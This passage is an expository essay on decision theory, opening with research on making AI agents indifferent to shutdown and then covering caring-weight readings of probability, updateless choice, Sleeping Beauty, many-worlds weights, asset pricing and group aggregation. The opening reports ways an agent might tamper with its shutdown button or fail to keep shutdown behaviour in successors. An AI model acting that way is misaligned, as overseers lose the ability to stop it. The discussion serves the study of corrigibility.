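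In 2010, Armstrong guessed that an AI system with an indifferent utility function would replace that function only with another indifferent one, unless something gave it a reason not to. He added that this was "not automatically true" and that designers would need to take great care. Soares and colleagues report that a later version of his method avoids the failure they found, but still makes the agent act as if it had incorrect beliefs, which can lead it to take bad gambles.

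Their own version has a similar problem. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected ordinary utility given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, as if committing to press the button after tails could prevent tails.

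Soares and colleagues think a form of counterfactual reasoning might solve this second problem. They are less hopeful about successors, because the method relies on compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown. It is also unclear how much an agent should give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour. If it had to preserve that behaviour above all else, it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

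*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) calls a property of an AI system reflectively stable if the system would keep that property when it had the choice to modify itself. It reports that early research found no utility function that was at once reflectively stable, indifferent to shutdown and directed at some other goal.

More recent proposals try to get around this. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that an agent shuts down on command, neither prevents nor causes the command, and otherwise pursues the goal. The method needs an extension to cover new agents that the original agent creates. Another proposal, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, has the agent compare possible futures only when they are the same length, so that it won't give up anything to prolong its own operation. According to *Corrigibility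 Transformation*, this can reduce the agent's performance, and the agent treats even a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Here too, a change to how the agent makes choices can have the effect of a false belief.

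## Reading credences as degrees of caring about worlds

Armstrong's designer could compare a system's altered utilities with the credence that the evidence supported. But evidence only adjusts the credences an agent already has, which leaves open what they should be before it has observed anything. Some decision theorists hold that the starting weight an agent gives a possible world measures how much it cares about what happens there, and is not a belief at all.

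### Four meanings for a weight

The computer scientist Wei Dai leans towards this view in the online post *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*. He compares four accounts of what a weight on a complete history of the world could mean.

| Which possible worlds are real | What the weight measures | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | belief that this is the real one | We know nothing about what made one world real, and most possible worlds contain no life |
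| All of them | belief that I am in this one | Before any observation, no world seems likelier than another, but the weights can't all be equal |
| All of them, to different degrees | how real this one is | We know nothing about what sets the degrees |
| All of them | how much I care about this one | The weights still seem arbitrary |

The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many worlds. If each had the same positive weight, the total would be infinite, and if each had a weight of zero, the total would be zero.

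Wei Dai thinks arbitrariness is the main problem for all four accounts. The starting weights should represent total ignorance, but any set of weights favours some worlds over others. One well-known proposal treats each world as the output of a computer program and roughly halves its weight for every extra binary digit in the program. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and we would have to choose a language before we knew anything.

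In Matolcsi's more recent essay *Probabilities are not the right concept*, a friend says there is a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. This seems plainly wrong, but a very short program in some contrived language produces the ordinary laws of physics plus Bigfoot in that room. With unlimited evidence, people who started with different languages would come to agree, but they may have to decide before then whether to open the door.

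Wei Dai argues that even if evolution has built useful expectations into our genes, the same question arises for evolution, because it would then be a learning process that needs its own starting weights.

He leans towards the caring account because it best accommodates arbitrary weights. We expect beliefs to have some basis, but people may just care about some things more than others. He concedes that this may only add another hard problem about values. Whatever the weights mean, the calculation of expected utility is the same, with each weight multiplied by a utility.

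### Choosing a policy in advance

The caring account also fits updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed for problems where conditioning seems to give bad advice. An ordinary agent observes something, conditions on it and then picks an act. An updateless agent never changes its original weights, and picks the policy that is best according to them. If c(w) is the caring weight of world w, and U(w, π) is the utility of what happens there under policy π, the agent maximises:

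sum over all worlds w of c(w) × U(w, π)

Usually this leads to the same acts as conditioning. Before the walker looked out of the window, her weights were 0.12 for a clear morning followed by rain and 0.24 for a clear morning followed by a dry day. A policy of taking the umbrella on clear mornings gains 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 from these worlds, and a policy of leaving it gains 0.24 × 10 = 2.4, so she plans to leave it, as she did after conditioning. Worlds with a cloudy morning contribute the same amount to both policies, because the policies differ only in what she does on clear mornings.

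The two methods can disagree when events in one world depend on what the agent would do in another. In a standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. You learn that the coin landed tails. If you condition on this, paying loses you $100. If you instead keep the original weights of one half, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent whose utility is proportional to money will pay.

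The caring account makes it less strange to pay after seeing tails. Your credence in heads should fall to zero when you see tails. But if the weight measures how much you care about a world where the coin landed heads, and that world is as real as yours, learning that you are not in it gives you no reason to care about it less. Updateless choice does not require this account, though. An agent with ordinary credences could have decided before the toss that paying was the best policy, and then kept to it.

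The example becomes harder to accept if the predictor returns every week and makes the same offer based on the same toss. The calculation is the same each time, so the updateless agent keeps paying. Someone who reads weights as credences will object that the agent is giving up money for a world that never existed. A defender of caring weights can deny this, but must also hold that the agent cares about the other world as much in the hundredth week as in the first.

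### Caring about simple worlds

The post *i like simplicity but not that much* responds to a stronger version of the view, held by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. He thinks that every mathematically possible world exists and that none exists more than any other. Some of these worlds have matched ours so far, but purple pumpkins are about to fall from their skies. Garrabrant cares more about worlds with simple laws, so he does what is best for them and does not prepare for pumpkins, but he does not call the pumpkin worlds unlikely.

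It may seem unfair to care less about people because their laws of physics are complicated. Garrabrant answers that he is trying to care about all worlds equally, but since there are infinitely many, he has to choose a way to measure them. For example, we can identify each world with an endless string of binary digits, of which a computer reads only as many as the world's program needs. One string in 2^10 begins with a given 10-digit program, and one in 2^30 begins with a given 30-digit program. If every string matters equally, the world with the shorter program matters 2^20 (about a million) times as much.

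The post that responds to him accepts much of this reasoning but doubts that we care so much about simplicity. Suppose everyone on Earth hears a voice from the sky, and a program needs 100 extra digits to describe this exception to the usual laws. The people who heard it would then matter 2^100 times less than people in an otherwise identical world where nobody did. The post's author would still consider a world with one such event fairly simple.

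A comment on the post gives a different reason for such weights. A brain holds a finite amount of information, so how it distributes concern over worlds cannot differ too much from some simplicity weighting. If so, simplicity weights may look reasonable to us even though we do not value simplicity itself.

### Sleeping Beauty

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty's bets depend on both her credences and how she counts her gains. Experimenters put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each awakening they give her a drug that makes her forget it. What should her credence in tails be when she wakes?

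"Halfers" say Sleeping Beauty's credence in tails should be 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always knew she would wake. "Thirders" say it should be 2/3, which leaves 1/3 for heads, because about two thirds of the awakenings would follow tails if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times.

Suppose that at each awakening Beauty can buy a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. She can't tell the awakenings apart, so she makes the same choice every time. Before the experiment, she can work out the highest price x that is worth paying as a policy. On heads she loses x once, and on tails she gains 1 − x twice. If she adds up her gains over the awakenings, she breaks even when:

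0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × 2 × (1 − x) = 0

The solution is x = 2/3. If she instead averages her gains over the awakenings, the factor of 2 disappears and x = 1/2.

Both calculations use the coin's chance of 1/2. But a thirder who considers only the ticket in front of her will also pay up to 2/3, and a halfer who does so will pay up to 1/2. The table gives the highest price for each combination of credence and method of counting.

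| Credence in tails on waking | Counts only the present ticket | Adds up all the tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 |

Beauty might therefore pay up to 2/3 for either of two reasons. She may think tails is twice as likely as heads, or she may think they are equally likely and count what happens after tails twice. If she does both, she double-counts the second awakening and will pay up to 4/5. She would then buy tickets at 0.75, which loses 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.125 on average.

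*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) examines whether results like these show which credence is right. It considers problems where the total payout is the sum of the payouts at each awakening. In these problems, a thirder who follows causal decision theory always maximises her expected total, but a halfer who follows it sometimes does not. For example, if tickets cost 0.6, the halfer refuses them, although buying them would gain 0.5 × 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1 on average.

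The halfer goes wrong by counting only one ticket, because her choice now does not cause her choice at the other awakening. If she followed evidential decision theory, she would treat her choice now as evidence that she makes the same choice at the other awakening, so she would count both tickets and buy them. The result therefore supports the thirder's credence only if causal decision theory is correct.

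Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, avoids the question of Beauty's credence and looks directly for the right decision. Beauty keeps the coin's chance of 1/2, treats her choices at different awakenings as linked, and picks the best policy. Her decision then depends on whether she adds or averages payoffs across awakenings, rather than on her credence. Her belief that the choices are linked is self-fulfilling, because if she holds it at every awakening, she reasons identically each time and so makes the same choice.

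Armstrong describes his theory as a version of updateless decision theory for problems of this kind. He notes that agents can use different rules to set credences about their own location and still always make the same decisions. If we replace the awakenings with separate copies of a person, the right choice can depend on whether the copies care about one another.

Matolcsi shows that the probability we infer from Beauty's choices depends on how she values the prize. Suppose that at each awakening she can choose between a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and a piece if a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh each time, is below p. We can take the p that makes her indifferent as her probability of heads. If eating two identical chocolates and forgetting both is twice as good as eating one, then 0.5 = 0.5 × p + 0.5 × 2p, and p is 1/3. If she instead thinks that repeating an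 experience she can't remember adds nothing, then on tails she cares only about getting chocolate at least once. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − p)^2, so p rises to about 0.38. If she valued the chocolate this way and the experimenters used the same random number at both awakenings, p would be 1/2.

Matolcsi looks for a prize whose value does not vary in this way, and suggests a new happy planet, far away and unaffected by anything on Earth. This works for questions about rain or inflation, but not for questions such as how many alien civilisations exist. One more planet may add less value to a universe already full of life, so even this prize does not fully satisfy Savage's assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state. Matolcsi therefore keeps probabilities for everyday questions but gives them up for questions about simulated worlds or copies of oneself, where he asks only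 which act leads to a better world.

### Caring about branches

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which began with the physicist Hugh Everett in 1957, raises a similar question about weights. On this interpretation, when Alice measures a particle that could be "up" or "down", the world divides into branches and both results occur. Quantum theory gives each result a number, its squared amplitude, which physicists normally treat as its probability. But if Alice is certain that both results will occur, it is hard to say what the number is a probability of.

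The philosopher Hilary Greaves proposed in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* that a rational person who accepts the interpretation should care about her future branches in proportion to their squared amplitudes. Suppose these are 0.9 for "up" and 0.1 for "down". A prize of 10 in the "up" branches is then worth 9 to Alice beforehand, and a prize of 50 in the "down" branches is worth 5. She prefers the first, as she would if she thought "up" had a 90 per cent chance. In Greaves's account, physics determines the caring weights and rationality requires every agent to use them, whereas Wei Dai's weights may differ from one agent to another.

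Critics ask why anyone has to weight branches by squared amplitude. The philosopher David Albert jokingly suggested giving extra weight to any branch in which he is fat, since it contains more of him. He was challenging defenders to explain why we should weight branches by squared amplitude rather than by body weight. Greaves discusses an attempt by the physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace to prove from decision theory that rational agents must use squared amplitudes.

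Huw Price, in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), objects that Alice's utilities might concern the whole branching world rather than each branch separately. Suppose she can give her successors 10 in the "up" branches and nothing in the "down" branches, or 8 in both. If the "up" branches have a weight of 0.9, the first option has the higher weighted total, 9 against 8, but she might choose the second because she dislikes inequality between branches. In a single world, only one result would occur, so there would be no such inequality. An agent with these preferences may not be maximising any weighted sum over branches. If she isn't, there is no product of weight and utility to divide between caring and belief.

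*Everett's Missing Postulate and the Born Rule* (2019) replies that Price treats Alice's successors as if they were different people. It also argues that branches are isolated, so the utility of what happens in one should not depend on what happens in the others. Events in one branch do not affect another, but people can object to inequality between groups that never meet, so it is not obvious that Alice would be irrational to care about inequality between her successors.

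Even if the caring measure determines how Alice should act, it may not explain why experiments support the many-worlds theory. *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019) distinguishes this epistemic problem from the practical one. Suppose Alice is undecided between a many-worlds theory that gives "up" a squared amplitude of 0.9 and a one-world theory that gives it a chance of 0.5. She makes ten measurements and gets "up" nine times. Under the one-world theory, her exact series of results had a chance of 1 in 1,024. Under the many-worlds theory, every series occurs in some branch. If she therefore assigned her evidence a probability of 1 under that theory, it would favour many worlds by 1,024 to 1, but so would any other series of ten results, including one with five ups and five downs.

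*Chance in the Everett interpretation* (2016) reports that Greaves (2007) and Greaves and Wayne Myrvold (2010) extended the Bayesian theory of evidence to treat branching and non-branching theories evenhandedly. In Alice's case, this means using the weight of a series wherever a one-world theory would use its chance. A series of nine ups and one down, in a particular order, has a weight of 0.9^9 × 0.1, or about 0.039, which favours the many-worlds theory by about 40 to 1. A series with five of each would favour the one-world theory by about 165 to 1.

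Alice has a good reason to plan to update like this, since she cares least about the branches where it would mislead her. It is less clear that this reason still holds for a successor who has already seen her results. If the many-worlds theory is true, one successor sees five ups and five downs, and rejects the theory. Alice cared little about that branch in advance, but this gives the successor in it no reason to think her evidence is misleading.

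*Chance in the Everett interpretation* answers that every theory of chance faces the same problem, because an unlucky series can also occur in a single world. This parallel is a fair defence of the method, but a very misleading series probably never occurs in a single world, whereas somebody certainly sees one in a branching world. The paper also goes further than Greaves by identifying squared amplitudes with chances. In *Probability in the Everett World*, Price asks what could make one caring measure better than another. In a single world, we might appeal to how often each result occurs, but in a branching world every frequency occurs in some branch.

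### Can a caring weight be mistaken?

Someone who is confident that her lottery ticket will win is mistaken if it loses. But if she instead cared mostly about worlds where it wins, the loss does not show that she cared wrongly. A commenter on Wei Dai's post therefore asks why anyone who accepts the caring account would not adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, which gives the most weight to worlds where everything turns out well.

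Caring about a world is different from wanting it to be the one you are in. If you care nine times as much about worlds where a coin lands heads as about worlds where it lands tails, you would rather receive a dollar in the heads worlds, but you need not hope for heads. Someone who cared only about worlds where her lottery ticket wins would spend her savings now and ignore the debts she would have in the worlds where it loses. Most people care about how they and their families would fare in those losing worlds, so giving weight only to the winning ones would misrepresent their values.

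Someone replying to the commenter asks whether he would put all his money into lottery tickets if every possible world were proved to be real, and suggests that if he wouldn't, he already cares more about simple worlds. But his refusal could equally show that he believes he would lose, so it does not favour reading credences as degrees of caring.

The commenter answers that he tried wishful thinking as a young man and it failed. Those failures rule out worlds where wishing had already worked, but not worlds where it starts to work tomorrow. Ordinary credences have the same limitation, since someone who expects wishing to keep failing must have started with a low credence in worlds where it starts to work tomorrow.

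Defenders can also say that many caring weights can be corrected. Suppose Beauty cares equally about worlds where a coin is fair and worlds where it lands heads 90 per cent of the time. If she says she cares equally about heads and tails on the next toss, she is mistaken, because her weights imply a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7 for heads. This shows how a weight derived from other weights can be wrong, but it does not explain how her basic weights could be.

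A commenter on the reply to Garrabrant argues that the same defence could protect any belief. In a large enough universe, some copies of you live in solar systems with a teapot in orbit between Mars and Jupiter. If you believe in such a teapot, you can say you care most about those copies. Garrabrant accepts that nothing objective distinguishes this position from his own. He compares this to ethics: he thinks killing really is bad, even though he can't point to an objective principle that makes it so.

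The commenter also imagines a society whose members disagree about which worlds are simple, and so about what a giant particle collider will find. After the experiment, those who expected the other result could say that they never made a prediction and that they live in a more complicated world than they had planned for. They would still act like anyone who had conditioned on the result, unless their choices somehow affected worlds where the collider found something else. An ordinary Bayesian whose prior favoured the wrong result could also deny having been irrational, but she would have to admit that people who expected the actual result had credences closer to the truth. On Garrabrant's view, each result occurs in some worlds and neither set of worlds is more real, so there is no single truth for anyone's weights to be close to.

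## Which description is easier to calculate with, communicate and combine

Even if no division between credence and caring is the true one, some are more convenient than others. Financial traders use probabilities that already include how much people value money in each state, because this makes prices easier to calculate. A weather forecaster who did the same would be much less useful to the public.

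### Probabilities for pricing

Suppose the economy will be in either a boom or a bust next year, and investors think the two are equally likely. They will be poorer in a bust, so an extra dollar will be worth twice as much to them in a bust as in a boom. Suppose the interest rate is zero, so a guaranteed dollar next year costs a dollar today. How much should a dollar cost today if it arrives only in a boom?

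Credence times value is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for a dollar in the boom and 0.5 × 2 = 1 for a dollar in the bust, so the first must cost half as much as the second. Together they must cost a dollar, which makes their prices 1/3 and 2/3. Economists call these numbers risk-neutral probabilities. An investor whose credences were 1/3 and 2/3, and who valued a dollar equally in both states, would pay the same prices.

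An asset that pays 3 in a boom and nothing in a bust costs 3 × 1/3 = 1, while one that pays 3 only in a bust costs 2. Both pay 1.5 on average, so the average return is 50 per cent on the first and −25 per cent on the second. Investors accept the average loss on the second asset because it works like insurance.

This statewise rescaling multiplies the credence in a boom by 2/3 and the credence in a bust by 4/3, which makes a dollar worth 1.5 units in both states. Karni and Schmeidler used the same convention when they gave small gains the same utility in every state.

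The convention saves a trader a lot of work, because she can find the weights without knowing anyone's credences or utilities. If the asset that pays 3 in a boom costs 1, the weight of a boom must be 1/3. She can then price other assets by taking averages. Suppose an option lets its owner buy that asset for 2 once the state is known, just before the asset pays. The option is worth 1 in a boom and nothing in a bust, so it costs 1/3. A third of the original asset pays the same amounts and also costs 1/3, which confirms the price. According to *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, professional traders often model losses as likelier than they really are for this reason.

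The weights are reliable only for small trades. Suppose an investor will have $200 in a boom and $100 in a bust, the two are equally likely, and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth. An extra dollar is then worth twice as much to her in the bust, so the weights imply that she should be indifferent to giving up $100 in the boom for $50 in the bust. But her expected utility depends on the product of her two possible fortunes, because the sum of two logarithms is the logarithm of the product. The trade would lower that product from 200 × 100 = 20,000 to 100 × 150 = 15,000, so she would refuse.

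The weights are also misleading as forecasts of how often busts occur. Over 30 years these investors expect 15 busts, but reading the weight of 2/3 as a forecast would give 20. *The Recovery Theorem* (Ross, 2015) describes a real case, in which prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, give a higher risk-neutral probability to a 25 per cent fall within a month than past returns suggest. We can't tell from the risk-neutral probability alone whether investors think such a fall is more likely than it has been historically or are willing to pay a lot for insurance against it.

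For some purposes, the mixed figure is the right one. Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2014), in *Misspecified Recovery*, quote a 2012 speech by Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, who argued that policymakers would do better to base their outlooks on risk-neutral probabilities. A programme that takes money from households in a boom and pays them in a bust can be worth having even if they lose a little on average, like the downhearted husband's investment, and the pricing weights account for this. But an official predicting how many people will claim unemployment benefit still needs the credence of 1/2.

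### Recovering beliefs from prices

Ross tried to separate investors' beliefs from their valuations using prices alone. His method needs a price for each possible move between states, such as the price during a boom of a dollar that arrives if next year is a bust. Suppose these are the prices:

| | Dollar if next year is a boom | Dollar if next year is a bust |
|---|---|---|
| Price during a boom | 0.5 | 1 |
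| Price during a bust | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Ross assumes that the value of a dollar depends only on the present state, apart from a constant discount for each year of delay. Let r be how many times more a dollar is worth in a bust than in a boom, and let δ be the discount factor. Each price is then a credence multiplied by δ and by the ratio between the value of a dollar next year and its value now. During a boom, the credences in a boom and a bust next year are therefore 0.5/δ and 1/(δ × r). During a bust, they are 0.25 × r/δ and 0.5/δ. Each pair of credences must add up to 1, so:

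0.5 + 1/r = δ

0.25 × r + 0.5 = δ

The only positive solution is r = 2 and δ = 1, which makes every credence 1/2. Ross proves that exactly one positive solution exists for any finite number of states, as long as the prices allow no riskless profit and the economy can eventually get from any state to any other.

However, the method gives a strange answer if the interest rate is zero in every state and the prices are 1/3 and 2/3 every year. The equations become 1/3 + 2/(3 × r) = δ and r/3 + 2/3 = δ, and the only positive solution is r = 1 and δ = 1. The method therefore implies that a dollar is always worth the same and that busts occur two years in three. Ross proves that his method always returns the risk-neutral probabilities when the interest rate is the same in every state. He admits that this may seem strange and explains that it depends on there being finitely many states.

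Borovička and colleagues show how Ross's method can give the wrong answer. Suppose each boom makes people permanently richer and each bust permanently poorer. The value of a dollar then depends on how many booms and busts there have been, not only on the present state. If each boom multiplies that value by 2/3, each bust multiplies it by 4/3 and the two are equally likely, then every year the price of a dollar to be paid the next year is 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3 if it is paid only in a boom and 0.5 × 4/3 = 2/3 if it is paid only in a bust. Ross's method would treat the investors' dislike of busts as a belief that busts are more likely than booms.

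The method can also fail if investors care about their long-term prospects in ways that consumption in the present state does not capture. If they are averse enough to risk, the method assigns too much probability to states where those prospects are poor. Borovička and colleagues regard the recovered probabilities as a long-term version of risk-neutral ones. They are useful for valuing payments in the distant future, but they match investors' beliefs only under special assumptions.

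Jensen, Lando and Pedersen (2019) study a version in which the credences for each future date are separate unknowns. Each extra date adds one price per state. It adds one fewer unknown credence than prices, because the credences for that date must add up to 1. By counting equations, they find that recovery is possible if there are at least as many dates as states. This count assumes that the number of unknown values of a dollar stays fixed as dates are added, which is false if booms and busts have permanent effects.

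### Utilities as lengths of descriptions

Utilities can also be converted into probabilities without changing the agent's credences. The researcher John Wentworth (posting as johnswentworth, 2021) does this with codes in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*. An efficient code uses short descriptions for common things, as Morse code uses a single dot for the letter E. If something has probability m, its ideal description is log2(1/m) binary digits, or bits, long.

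We can choose a "target" probability for each outcome x so that better outcomes have shorter descriptions:

m(x) = 2^u(x) / (sum of 2^u over all outcomes)

The length for x is then a constant minus u(x). Each extra unit of utility shortens it by one bit, so an agent that minimises the expected length also maximises expected utility. The table applies this to the walker, after dividing her original utilities by 5.

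| Outcome | Utility | Target probability | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0 | 1/7 | 2.81 |
| Dry, encumbered | 1 | 2/7 | 1.81 |
| Dry, free | 2 | 4/7 | 0.81 |

Taking the umbrella has a length of 1.81. Leaving it has an expected length of 0.6 × 2.81 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 2.01, so she takes the umbrella, as before.

Expected length is the sum of two standard quantities from information theory, entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and divergence measures how far the outcome's real probabilities are from the target ones. Taking the umbrella has an entropy of 0 and a divergence of 1.81, while leaving it has an entropy of 0.97 and a divergence of 1.04. Leaving it would bring the probabilities closer to the target, but taking it is better overall because the result is certain.

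If every act led to the same entropy, the agent would only have to make the world look as much like the target as possible. Wentworth points out that we can always make the entropy the same by including the outcomes of all random processes in the description of the world. He hopes results from information theory will then help prove theorems about agents.

But the division between entropy and divergence depends on the arbitrary unit of utility. If we double the walker's utilities, the entropy of leaving the umbrella is still 0.97 bits, but the advantage of taking it rises from 0.2 bits to 0.4. So we can't conclude that the walker has a separate liking for predictability with a definite strength.

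A commenter objects that a large gain in utility may save very few bits. Someone might dislike a random quarter of 2^100 states and like all the others equally. Confining the world to the states she likes would reduce the bits needed to identify the state from 100 to only 99.58. But this calculation uses a code that gives all the remaining states descriptions of the same length, instead of the code based on her utilities. If she gives the states she likes a utility of 1 and the rest 0, the code based on her utilities uses one bit less for each state she likes than for each state she dislikes.

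Another commenter notes that, unlike the Jeffrey–Bolker transformation, this method does not use the agent's beliefs. The target probabilities therefore can't be used to predict what will happen. For example, the walker's target gives being dry and free a probability of 4/7, although her credence in dry weather is only 0.4.

### Forecasts for people with other aims

Suppose a weather forecaster believes there is a 20 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. He thinks getting caught in the rain is bad enough that rainy days should count four times as much as dry ones. He therefore multiplies the odds of rain, 1 to 4, by four and announces a 50 per cent chance.

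A couple planning a garden wedding can hire a tent for $300. Without one, rain would do $1,000 of damage. If the forecaster had announced a 20 per cent chance of rain, they would have expected $200 of damage and done without the tent. Because he announced 50 per cent, they expect $500 of damage and hire it, which costs them $100 more than it saves on average. The announcement would also mislead a gardener whose plants need rain, because the forecaster raised the probability to account for a harm that does not affect her.

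The couple could undo the weighting if they knew the factor was four. But a forecaster who thinks rain is as likely as not, and gives it no extra weight, would also announce 50 per cent. A forecaster who also has to announce the factor could simply announce his credence instead.

A credence can also be scored. One common method, the Brier score, gives a forecast r a penalty of (1 − r)^2 if it rains and r^2 if it doesn't. A forecaster whose credence in rain is p expects a penalty of:

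p × (1 − r)^2 + (1 − p) × r^2 = p × (1 − p) + (r − p)^2

The penalty is lowest when r equals p, so the forecaster does best by announcing his credence. Suppose it rains on 20 out of 100 days like this one. A forecast of 20 per cent has an average penalty of 0.16, and a forecast of 50 per cent has one of 0.25. A forecaster who correctly judges the chance to be 20 per cent but announces 50 gets the worse score, so the score no longer measures how good his judgement is.

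The argument that scoring penalties encourage honest forecasts assumes that the forecaster minds a penalty equally on rainy and dry days. If he believed the chance of rain was 20 per cent but minded penalties four times as much when it rained, he would do best by announcing 50 per cent. His announcements, like bets, therefore depend on both his probabilities and how much he minds the outcomes. But the public can still compare his announcements with the weather, whatever his reasons for making them.

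Commenters on the post about April and Autumn give two practical reasons for keeping credences accurate in private as well. First, changing one credence affects others. Suppose half of successful ventures need a second warehouse and no failed ones do. If the founder raises her credence in success from 0.1 to 0.9, her credence that she will need the warehouse rises from 0.05 to 0.45, and she will rent it too early unless she also remembers to rescale the utilities in that decision. Second, nobody knows a better way to find the right combination of credence and utility than to get each right separately.

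### A wager that both people want

When several people decide together, the division between credence and utility can change the decision. Ruth and Colin, who share their finances, are considering a wager on whether a new railway line will open by December. Ruth's credence that it will is 0.9, and Colin's is 0.1. If the line opens, Ruth gains 1 unit of utility and Colin loses 1. If it doesn't, Ruth loses 1 and Colin gains 1. Each also pays a broker a fee worth 0.1 units of utility. Without the wager, both get 0.

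Ruth expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.7, and Colin expects the same. Suppose they decide as a group by averaging their credences and averaging their utilities. The table shows the result with their original credences, and then with each person's description rewritten to use a credence of 1/2 and compensating utilities. The utilities include the fee.

| | Credence that it opens | Utility if it opens | Utility if not | Expected utility |
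|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.9 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.7 |
| Colin | 0.1 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Group | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Ruth, rewritten | 0.5 | 1.62 | −0.22 | 0.7 |
| Colin, rewritten | 0.5 | −0.22 | 1.62 | 0.7 |
| Group, rewritten | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The group refuses the wager under the first description and accepts it under the second, although Ruth's and Colin's individual choices are the same under both. Rescaling preserves each person's product of credence and utility, but it can change the product of their average credence and average utility.

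Each decision is reasonable if the description behind it is true. If Ruth and Colin disagree about whether the railway will open, the wager only moves money between them and costs them the broker's fees. But suppose they agree that the chances are even, and that Ruth will have to move house if the line opens and Colin will lose his job if it doesn't, so each values money nine times as much in one case as in the other. The wager then insures them both, and they should accept it.

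The group could avoid the problem by averaging the expected utilities that Ruth and Colin each calculate with their own credences. This gives 0.7 under either description. But the group would then accept the wager even if the only basis for accepting it was a factual disagreement in which at least one of them must be badly wrong.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Economists often assume the Pareto principle, which requires a group to prefer one option to another if all its members do. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) rejects it for cases like the first version of Ruth and Colin. In his example, everyone in a small, poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want the old way of life to disappear and think the bridge will bring in enough people and products to end it. The others love the old way of life and think the bridge will hardly affect it.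 Mongin calls this agreement spurious because it comes from opposite beliefs and opposite desires. Since the two groups' reasons conflict, someone deciding on their behalf can't use those reasons to justify the bridge.

The principle can also conflict with the requirement that the group maximise expected utility. Suppose the group treats Ruth and Colin equally, so that "Ruth wins" and "Colin wins" have the same utility for it. If a fair coin decided the winner, each would expect to lose the fee of 0.1, so both would refuse and the group would have to refuse too. The group's utility for either of them winning must therefore be below 0. No credence about the railway could then make the original wager worth accepting for the group, although both members want it. Mongin discusses a general theorem of this kind, under which a group that meets both requirements must adopt the credences or the utilities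 of a single member, if such a group can exist at all.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give up the full Pareto principle. In their example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each gives winning a utility of 1, calling it off 0 and losing −5. Each will fight only if his credence p that he will win satisfies p − 5 × (1 − p) > 0, so both want the duel because each has a credence above 5/6 that he will win. If we average their credences and utilities, the duel has an expected utility of −2. Gilboa and colleagues deny that the men's agreement gives society a reason to favour the duel, though they don't conclude that society should prevent it.

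They apply the principle only when everyone is indifferent between the options and agrees on the probabilities of their possible results. From this they prove that the group's credences must be a weighted sum of its members' credences, and its utilities a weighted sum of their utilities. The result for utilities follows from a theorem John Harsanyi proved in 1955 for people who share the same probabilities.

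The result about credences is more surprising. Part of the reason is that if everyone gives an event a credence of 1/2, nobody minds swapping the prize they get if it happens with the prize they get if it doesn't. The group must then be indifferent to the swap too, so its credence is also 1/2.

The weights for credences can differ from the weights for utilities, so a group can trust its better forecasters more while giving everyone's interests equal weight. With equal weights for their utilities, Ruth and Colin would still refuse the wager, because it loses 0.1 in both states.

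*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a different test, in which a unanimous preference counts only if some shared belief could justify it for everyone. Ruth gains from the wager only if the chance that the line opens is above 0.55, and Colin only if it is below 0.45, so no shared belief could justify the wager for both. If someone paid each of them 0.1 to take part instead of charging a fee, a shared belief that the chance is 1/2 would justify it for both.

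All these tests depend on how we separate credence from utility. Ruth and Colin fail both the 2004 and the 2013 tests with their original credences, but they pass both if we redescribe both of them as having a credence of 1/2, because they then have the same beliefs. Mongin excludes state-dependent utilities in a footnote, and the other two tests need the same restriction. Without it, an observer who sees only what Ruth and Colin choose can't tell whether their agreement is spurious.

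Even when people agree on how likely something is, a group should not always adopt their view. Mongin describes an urn of black balls and a few white ones, say 10 per cent. Two people each draw a ball privately and put it back, then say how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even (zero or two). Someone who drew a white ball says 0.1, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both say 0.1, the average of their credences is also 0.1. But an observer can infer from their answers that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even.

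Averaging people's opinions ignores what each opinion reveals about that person's private evidence. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) similarly objects that the restricted Pareto condition can require a group to adopt preferences that all its members would abandon if they pooled their information.

### A machine that acts for two people

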